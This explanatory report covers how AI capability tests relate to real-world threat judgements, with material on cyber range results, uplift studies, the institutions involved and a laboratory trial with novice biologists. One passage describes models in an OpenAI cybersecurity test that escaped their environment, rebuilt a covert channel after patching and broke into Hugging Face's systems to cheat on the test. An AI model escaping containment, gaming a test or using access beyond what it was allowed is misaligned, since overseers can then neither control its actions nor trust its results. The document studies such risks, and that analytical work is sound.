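# Judging the real-world threat from AI capabilities: which institutions contribute what

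## What has to be judged and which institutions take part

AI companies and several governments test new AI models for abilities that could help somebody do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, growing a dangerous virus or making a chemical weapon. Passing such a test is bad news because it means the model can do the dangerous task. If a company reports that its newest model has passed, should it release the model, restrict it to certain users, or withhold it?

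The test alone cannot answer the question, because most of what the answer depends on lies outside the model. Somebody has to want to use the ability. The model's help has to work in a real laboratory or on a real network. The harm also has to be likely and serious enough to outweigh what people lose when the company holds the model back. Virologists, police officers, intelligence analysts and health departments each know only part of this, including things the company does not know.

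US officials distinguished capability from threat in December 2026. Three government cyber bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The discoveries are a finding about capability, while the officials' assessment of the danger is a threat judgement. A threat judgement is a reasoned conclusion about how likely and how serious misuse or harmful action is in the world, and it should include a stated level of confidence.

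### The basic terms

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform a defined task. An evaluator might give the model access to a simulated company network and record whether it reaches the payroll server. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often give US government evaluators models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Safeguards reduce misuse through refusals, automatic filters, identity checks and account monitoring. Passing a test without them shows that the model can do the task, but not whether an ordinary customer could get the released version to do it.

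Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Having 4.7 times the odds means being less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10 in 100 people in the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 34 in 100 would have succeeded with the model, not 47. The paper also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed the multi-stage physical work. Uplift therefore depends on the person and the task, and a figure for writing instructions does not apply to carrying them out.

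The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* (2016), written for a programme that tests banks with simulated attacks, defines a threat as someone or something that exploits a weakness in a target. This is stricter than common usage, which often applies the word to anything worrying. Under the Bank's definition, a criminal who exploits a vulnerability such as a weak password is a threat, but the password itself is not.

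Risk is the probability of a harm in a stated period together with its severity. "A one in a thousand chance, this year, of an attack that kills 50,000 people" describes a risk; "AI could enable a pandemic" does not, because it gives neither a probability nor a period. Expected harm multiplies the two numbers:

expected harm = probability × severity = 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 deaths a year.

A 50% chance each year of an attack that kills 100 people also comes to 50 expected deaths a year. A government may reasonably treat those two risks differently, which is a reason to report probability and severity separately as well as their product.

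Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or government has said that extra measures apply. Company safety frameworks contain several, and the US government has one for cyber ability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a classified test that decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". A risk threshold is a level of risk above which someone considers an activity unacceptable, such as (again an invented figure) a chance of more than one in 100,000 a year of an attack that kills a thousand people. An evaluator can tell from test scores whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but to tell whether it has crossed a risk threshold, they also need to know about attackers, defences and consequences.

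### Capability, intent and opportunity

Security analysts usually break a threat down into three parts. *Cyber Intelligence Part 5* (Lee, 2015) defines intent as a malicious actor's desire to go after a particular target, capability as the means of doing so (a type of malware, say), and opportunity as the opening the actor needs, which may be a weakness in software, hardware or staff. Lee requires all three to be present, so a gang with the motive and the malware is no threat, for the time being, to an organisation that offers it no way in.

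AI testers use "capability" to mean what a model can do, while threat analysts use it to mean what an attacker can do. A model adds to an attacker's capability only when the attacker has access to it and can use its help, and the attacker still has to get whatever else the attack requires from other sources. As CSIS puts it, a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. The same test result can therefore be consistent with a negligible threat from a novice and a serious threat from a state that already has centrifuges.

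A columnist in SecurityWeek argues that opportunity is the part of a threat that defenders control, and that much of it comes from poor maintenance and oversight. But an AI model that finds unknown flaws in software gives an attacker new openings as well as new skill. Defenders can use the same ability to close openings. CSIS reports that the systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Whether such a model adds to the threat or reduces it depends partly on who gets to use it first.

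Not all analysts define the elements of a threat in the same way. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, counts opportunity as part of capability and adds targeting as a separate element, meaning how narrowly and persistently an adversary goes after a given organisation. Its account of intent is also fuller than Lee's because it includes the consequences the adversary wants to avoid. This is relevant to biological weapons, since a group might be able to start an outbreak but not want one that reaches its own supporters.

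The concept of intent is hard to apply when the AI system itself does the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as summarised by CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. There was no human attacker whose plans an intelligence service could have discovered beforehand. US agencies now call such an event a "control incident". Their October 2026 guidance, as described by the National Law Review, defines it as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's own controls. This excludes cases where an agent follows an outsider's hidden instructions. For control incidents, the threat assessment has to consider how the model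 tends to behave when a task is hard and supervision is thin, instead of what an attacker intends. Most of the evidence for that is in developers' logs.

### The judgements in order

Getting from the laboratory's test result to a decision requires nine judgements. The institution that makes one judgement is seldom the best placed to make the next.

1. What the test result shows. The developer knows the model best and usually ran the test. It also earns money from a release, so a government testing centre should check the work or repeat it.
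2. Which threat scenario the ability fits, meaning a written account of who would cause the harm, through which steps, against what target and defences. Scientists in the field and security analysts have to write this together: the scientists know the steps and the analysts know the attackers.
3. Whether the steps would work in practice. This is for people who do comparable work themselves, such as virologists, chemists and the engineers who defend networks. They look for the limiting step, the one that most often stops an attacker.
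4. Which actors have the intent, and what they already possess. Intelligence agencies are best placed here, because states and organised groups hide both.
5. Whether anyone has already tried. Police have the criminal cases, and AI developers have the records of their own users.
6. How bad the consequences would be. Health agencies can judge this for an outbreak or a chemical release. For an attack on a power grid or a hospital network, the cyber defence agency and the operators know most.
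7. How likely and how serious the harm is when all of this is put together. The job calls for risk analysts who can see the whole file, the classified part included, and who do not work for the developer.
8. How much risk is acceptable. Expertise does not answer this one, since it weighs some people's safety against other people's benefits. It belongs to elected governments and the regulators that answer to them, although developers now settle much of it in their own frameworks.
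9. Which restriction to impose, if any. The developer operates most of the controls, and only a government can compel a developer that declines to use them.

The third judgement matters because of how attacks are built. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2020), a Lockheed Martin paper first published in 2011, divides a computer intrusion into seven stages, from researching the target to acting inside its network. The intruder has to get through every stage, so a defender who blocks one of them stops the attempt. An AI model therefore changes little if it helps with a stage that never held anyone back, but even modest help at the limiting stage may change a great deal. The Bank of England cautions that real attacks are less orderly than the seven-stage scheme, which also leaves out the attacker's motives, collusion by insiders, and attacks that several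 groups carry out in pieces.

The order saves work, because an early "no" can end the inquiry. If competent chemists agree that a synthesis route would fail, nobody needs to count the groups that might attempt it. But later evidence is sometimes a reason to return to an earlier step. For example, a police case that fits none of the written scenarios is a reason to write a new scenario.

### The institutions and their current names

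The same few bodies come up again and again in this work, and some of the American ones have recently changed their names.

- AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the models, run the first tests and operate the safeguards.
- The US testing centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, a change that the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), on NIST's own page.
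- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director decides which models are covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of hospitals, banks and utilities to defend theirs.
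- The National Cyber Director, at present Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House.
- The UK AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is the British government's body for testing advanced models.
- The UK National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It advises organisations on defence and helps them when an attack succeeds.
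- Health agencies, such as the US Department of Health and Human Services and the UK Health Security Agency, watch for outbreaks and organise the response to them.

CAISI comes closest to bringing the American bodies together, though its remit covers only some of the judgements listed. NIST says that the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. According to Edwards, it had carried out more than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. NIST names as its partners the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. This list, which is not exhaustive, includes no health agency, whereas CSIS recommends that the Department of Health and Human Services help to design such tests. The centre's place in government may be changing. CNA's *US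 AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by the news site The Information that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

The "super intelligence" in the centre's new name comes from an order that President Trump signed in late September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports. For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, but the order asks officials to work on a possible new definition within 60 days. The December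 statement on encryption, which the NSA published jointly with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, uses the new wording, while Executive Order 14409, from June, uses "AI".

Unless it says otherwise, a US government document from after September 2026 that reports on the risks of "SI" is about AI in the ordinary sense, including models already on sale. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns that the two meanings could be confused.

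## Why a test result is not a threat judgement, and what a threat scenario adds

A test result describes one model doing one task, with particular tools, against a target built for the test. To judge the threat from this result, an assessor has to assume things that the test did not check. If those assumptions are wrong, the real danger may be smaller or larger than the score suggests.

Results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how dangerous a system will be in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One reason is that many tests do not measure what they are meant to measure. For example, a model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, which inflates its score. Another reason is that real users behave differently from testers. Bengio and colleagues also describe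 a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every failure.

### What a test leaves open

With tests of dangerous abilities, five inferences need separate checking.

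1. From the test task to the real task. Evaluators rarely let a model do the dangerous thing itself, so they choose a substitute, such as written questions about a virus or a break-in at a fictional company. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. Real attackers do not draw their problems from a question set.
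2. From one step to the whole chain. A model can be good at every step of an attack and still seldom finish one. If an attack has 32 steps and the model gets through each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it completes 0.95³² ≈ 19% of its attempts.
3. From the tester's skill to the user's. Professional evaluators know how to instruct a model, connect it to tools and recognise a wrong answer. A novice may get much less out of the same model, and a state's hackers may get more.
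4. From "with the model" to "with the model rather than other tools". A model that writes a working attack program adds little if the attacker could have downloaded one. Settling this takes a comparison group without the model, as in the uplift studies that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A test in which the model works alone has no such group.
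5. From an undefended target to a defended one. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set an AI attacker on two simulated networks, one of them modelled on a technology company with about 20 machines. With nobody defending them, both fell. In Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), a press release about exercises on the same commercial platform, the company claims that active AI defenders cut attackers' success from 100% to 0%. Alias Robotics sells such defences, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* gave its defenders a 30-minute head start, so the zero deserves some suspicion. Even a much smaller effect would matter to a hospital or a bank.

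### The UK's 32-step network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published enough about one of its tests to show how these inferences work in practice. The test uses a cyber range called "The Last Ones". A cyber range is a simulated network where people or AI models can carry out attacks without hurting anybody. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, which the evaluators group into nine milestones, and it includes surveying the network, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

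In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of the test, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts.

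With only ten attempts per version, the improvement from three successes to six is less certain than it looks. Two versions that each finished 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of progress. The April version could not complete it, but the May version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

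AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once somebody had given it access. The test range had no active defenders and none of the defensive software that real networks often have, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore said that it could not be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The range measures the middle of an attack. A real attacker would also need to get into the network, go unnoticed, and have a reason to attack.

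AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, "Zero Energy", simulates a company network with stronger security. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately planted a way through it. A US security company helped build the range, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, and that GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed a run.

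Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats about the result: the models' safeguards were off, the network had automatic protection but no security staff, and its software lacked the latest patches. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and said it was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

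The word "hardened" has no fixed meaning either. In September, the testing firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets" (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). In December, the same model got through AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be true because the targets were different, but someone who read only one could easily have misjudged the model.

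Haigh then made a threat judgement, based on the security practices that the NCSC often sees. He thought the newest models might be able to break into a proportion of British companies' networks without human help, and called this "perhaps likely". The NCSC knows about those practices because it sees how British companies run their networks, which no test of a model could show.

### Why a pass sets a minimum and a failure rules out little

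A model that fails a task might succeed with a different prompt, set of tools or budget, so a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. This is why AISI writes "at least capable" and why Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common class of software flaw. Another team then connected the same model to better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had judged the model safe based on the first score would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of 14 or more.

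That happened in 2024, but newer models have produced similar surprises. AISI normally limits how much text a model may process on each of its shorter cyber tasks, so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest of these tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked models as attackers without giving them supporting software, but the ranking no longer held once they had a cheap program to help them, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. On "Cooling Tower", too, the April failure was weak evidence about attacks on industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range.

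Failures in a few trials are also statistically weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker whose model works 20% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. This is most worrying for victims who don't monitor their networks, because on a monitored network the first failure may raise the alarm and end the attack.

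A pass has weaknesses too, because it shows only that a model can do at least what it did to pass, which may not be the task the test set. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat on a test. If nobody had noticed, evaluators could have credited them with skills they had not shown and missed the break-in, which was the more alarming achievement.

Tests can understate danger for reasons unrelated to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that "Zero Energy", AISI's simulated network, may be more secure than many live company networks. Real attackers can also work with a model. Help Net Security reports that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but expected that a person steering them could improve the results. Expert predictions are not a reliable guide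 either. AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy" and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, and its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

### Harm without an attacker

The Hugging Face break-in provides a kind of evidence that cyber ranges do not, because the systems belonged to a working company. It shows that models can get from a test environment into somebody else's production systems, but a single success is not enough to estimate how often they would succeed.

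There had been warnings. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had accidentally given models in training some impossible tasks a few weeks earlier, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. Nobody had told them to conduct cyber operations. OpenAI discovered the coordination when it caused an outage, then patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in. CSIS adds that other frontier models have since escaped from cyber tests.

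An ordinary threat scenario would have missed all of this because it starts with someone who wants to do harm, and in this case nobody did. In AISI's April test, the evaluators explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack, so the result shows what the model can do on request but not what it might do unasked.

In such cases, the scenario has to describe the model's task, what the model gains by breaking the rules, which systems it can reach and who is monitoring it, instead of an attacker's motive. The target may be whatever is useful for the task. The limiting step is then likely to be containment, meaning the barriers between the model and the outside world. According to Mathur, AISI ran its "Zero Energy" tests with the internet switched off, which is a sensible precaution with models that can break rules in this way.

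### How to write a threat scenario

A good scenario turns the inferences that a test leaves open into questions that particular people can answer. CSIS pictures the problem as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is what the actor can climb with: money, skill, materials, staff, and now AI. Most actors start with some of the rungs already in place. CSIS recommends that an evaluation should establish six things, which can be put as questions:

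1. What is the harmful outcome, and when does it become feasible?
2. Who is the actor, and what do they already have?
3. Which bottleneck does the model remove or weaken?
4. How does that change the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the attack, or the expertise it takes?
5. Which human interventions and physical constraints remain?
6. Could the same ability also strengthen the defence?

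In an invented case, a criminal gang wants to lock the records of a regional hospital and demand a ransom. The gang has carried out extortion before, but only one of its members is skilled at breaking into networks. The hospital has a small IT department and nobody on watch at night. In outline, the gang has to get into the network, take control of it, go unnoticed until it has locked the records, make the hospital pay, and turn the payment into money it can spend.

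The writer should next ask people who have investigated such attacks to identify the limiting step, the one most likely to fail. How much a model raises the attack's chance of success depends mostly on whether it helps with that step. Suppose that taking control of the network succeeds 10% of the time, and each of the other four steps succeeds 80% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds in 0.8⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 4% of attempts. A model that made one of the easier steps certain to succeed would raise this to 5%, while one that made the limiting step certain would raise it to 41%.

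How much these test results matter depends on why most gangs fail. If they fail because they lack the skilled labour to take control of a network, then GPT-6.2 Astra is a serious change. It did that kind of work in every run on "Zero Energy", at a median cost of $168, where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. If gangs mostly fail because somebody notices them, the newer models may change much less. In Irregular's tasks on evading detection, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 52%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Evaluators cannot know which explanation is right without asking investigators where gangs fail.

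It makes sense to choose the tests only at this point. For this gang, one useful test would run the model against a network with defences like the hospital's, including whatever monitoring the hospital actually has. Another would give moderately skilled people the released model, with its safeguards in place, and compare them with similar people who have only their usual tools. No test of a model will show whether the hospital would pay or whether the gang could launder the money.

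Evaluators can sometimes test models on a more realistic target than a fictional company. AISI spent two weeks using several advanced models to look for faults in a staging copy of its own research platform. The models found a previously unknown error that would have let attackers impersonate other users, and AISI fixed it. This was defensive work on one platform, but it showed that models can find such errors in a real system with real defences. It is also relevant to the sixth CSIS question, since the hospital's IT department could use a model in the same way.

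AI models could have far more dangerous biological capabilities than evaluators have time to test. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), by Pannu and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that evaluators should start with those that could lead to harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic, and test for them before a model is released, while there is still time to add protections. To identify these capabilities, the paper proposes drawing on biologists' decades of work on which kinds of legitimate research could also cause an outbreak.

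This ranking is based on consequences, whereas the CSIS questions are mostly about difficulty. CSIS warns that how hard a gate is to pass does not show how bad the outcome would be, so an evaluator needs to consider both. A capability that could contribute to a pandemic belongs near the top of the list even if most people could not do the laboratory work. The evaluator then has to specify in the scenario who could do that work and who could not.

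### How scenarios go wrong

The most tempting mistake is to build the scenario around existing tests. The range in "The Last Ones" starts with the attacker already having access to the network, so a scenario written to fit it would start with the gang inside the hospital's systems and end when it had the data. It would leave out getting in and getting paid, either of which might be the limiting step. In biology, written questions are much cheaper to set than laboratory trials are to run, which makes it convenient to decide that planning is what holds attackers back, although the laboratory trial described earlier suggests that the physical work may matter more. Scenario writers can avoid this mistake by listing the steps before looking at the available tests, then marking which steps are untested.

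A writer can also wrongly treat a danger as gone after ruling out one route to it. If chemists show that a particular synthesis would fail, chemical weapons might still be made another way. Barnett and Thiergart also warn of routes that no evaluator has thought of. For example, they suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people have missed. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues say in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the risk is not necessarily low when a red team (testers who play the attacker) finds nothing.

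A scenario about a named gang, a particular hospital and a weak password is easier to picture than "criminals extort a hospital", and people may find it more convincing. But it is less probable, because every added detail excludes some of the ways the attack could happen. A scenario needs enough detail for experts to check its steps, but whoever judges the likelihood should estimate it for the whole range of similar attacks.

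Scenarios about AI also go out of date quickly. Haigh advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably obsolete. He also cited AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones. He expects models with abilities comparable to Astra's to be openly available during 2027. A scenario that depends on the developer refusing the gang's requests or closing its account will be out of date once the gang can run such a model itself.

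### Can capability stand in for risk?

All this takes time, and developers and governments often act on the test result alone. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI defines that level by what the model can do, such as devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The definition does not cover who would use the ability, or how often.

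There are good reasons to act on test results. Evaluators can test a model in days or weeks, whereas evidence about attackers accumulates slowly and the attackers hide much of it. They can also repeat tests and compare the results, which is hard to do with judgements about intent. Precaution is also reasonable when the harm could be very large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Several companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025. They could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards.

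The case is stronger because abilities spread quickly. If an ability found only in closed models today will be in downloadable ones within months, it matters less which attackers have access to it now. Defenders can use the time before it spreads to prepare, but they would lose that time by waiting for the first confirmed attack.

However, capability tests do not measure risk directly, and a high score can be a false alarm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported a sceptical argument in June 2026: GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. AISI's figures support the comparison, since GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The sceptics are right that the disaster some people expected did not happen, but a few quiet weeks do not show that the ability is harmless. Attackers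 may need time to adopt a new tool, safeguards may be holding them back, and some successful attacks may not have come to light.

False alarms also do harm. Restricting a model keeps it from the hospital's IT department as well as from the gang, and if the gang has another way to attack, the restriction makes the hospital less safe. A low score doesn't justify relaxing either, because failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

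Capability is therefore a reasonable trigger for measures that a developer can take quickly and undo later, such as delaying a release for a few weeks while others write the scenarios. It is a poor basis for deciding how long to keep a restriction or how much benefit to give up for it. Applying OpenAI's own threshold also takes more than testing the model. One of its two criteria, set out in *Path to Astra*, is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Judging whether a model meets this criterion requires knowing how well real critical systems are defended, and most of that knowledge is outside OpenAI.

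## What scientists in the field contribute

In biology and chemistry, someone can follow correct and complete instructions and still fail repeatedly for reasons that no written protocol mentions. People who do laboratory work know many of those reasons. Test designers seldom see such failures because written questions don't require anyone to carry out the experiment.

Laboratory work requires equipment, materials and practised skill as well as written knowledge. Scientists call this skill tacit knowledge, meaning what people learn by doing and cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a cell culture free of contamination or judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. A language model can explain these tasks and comment on a photograph of the cells, but the user still has to do the work.

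Scientists can also tell which mistakes would only delay a project and which could ruin it. A novice who contaminates a culture throws it away and loses a few days, but one who assembles the wrong piece of DNA without noticing may do everything afterwards perfectly and end up with nothing. Help from a model in avoiding the DNA mistake may therefore determine whether the project succeeds, not just how long it takes. Software that grades a model's answers may miss the difference between these mistakes. According to *SciHazard* (2026), which proposes a new test of scientific misuse, existing automated graders lack expertise in the field, which leaves a significant gap between their scores and real-world risk. Human graders have the expertise but are often costly, as *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points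 out.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is an attempt to put some of this practical knowledge into a written exam. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. They left out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model. Of the 279 questions, 172 involve an image and 107 are text only.

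*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each question offers 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones. To set a baseline, experts who had not seen a question before got 15 to 30 minutes to answer it, using anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged about 22%.

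The experts knew a good deal more than their score suggests, because a question counted as right only if they judged every statement in it correctly. If every question had five statements, somebody who judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would get 0.74⁵ ≈ 22% of the questions right. Somebody who guessed would get 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

By 2025 the leading model already did better than 94% of the expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities. In November 2026 the developers of Beam ranked it among the highest-scoring models, though only on the text questions, where experts had averaged 21.1%. Beating the experts no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative, and that recent progress is mostly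 on the difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks.

A high score shows that a model can find the right answer to a practical problem that an expert has already described, but a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help people do the physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants each worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour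 sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

The participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Five people in the internet group and four in the group with models did so.

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
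|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

(The counts for the last three rows follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.)

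The ratio in the first row is (4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79, so the people with models did slightly worse. But there were only nine successes in total, and two more in the model group would have put it ahead. The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was much too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had raised the success rate from 5 in 71 to 10 in 71, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If models had tripled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

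The trial does, however, rule out a gain as large as the researchers assumed when they planned it, for these novices, these models and these eight weeks. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, which does not rule out a doubling of a low success rate.

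Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the same analysis gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so a risk estimate should not multiply the 1.42 across those tasks, which would give 1.42³ ≈ 2.9.

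Other results also suggested that the model helped modestly. A larger share of the model group reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The model group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tested many outcomes without correcting for how many they tested, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but nearly all favor the model group.

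The models in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Participants with models made their first request for materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how a task is done.

The scientists also underestimated the difficulty. In planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. A separate panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. The panel overestimated both the novices' ability and how much the model would help them. Experts know which steps are hard for other experts, but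 they may have forgotten how much harder those steps are for beginners.

### What the trial leaves open

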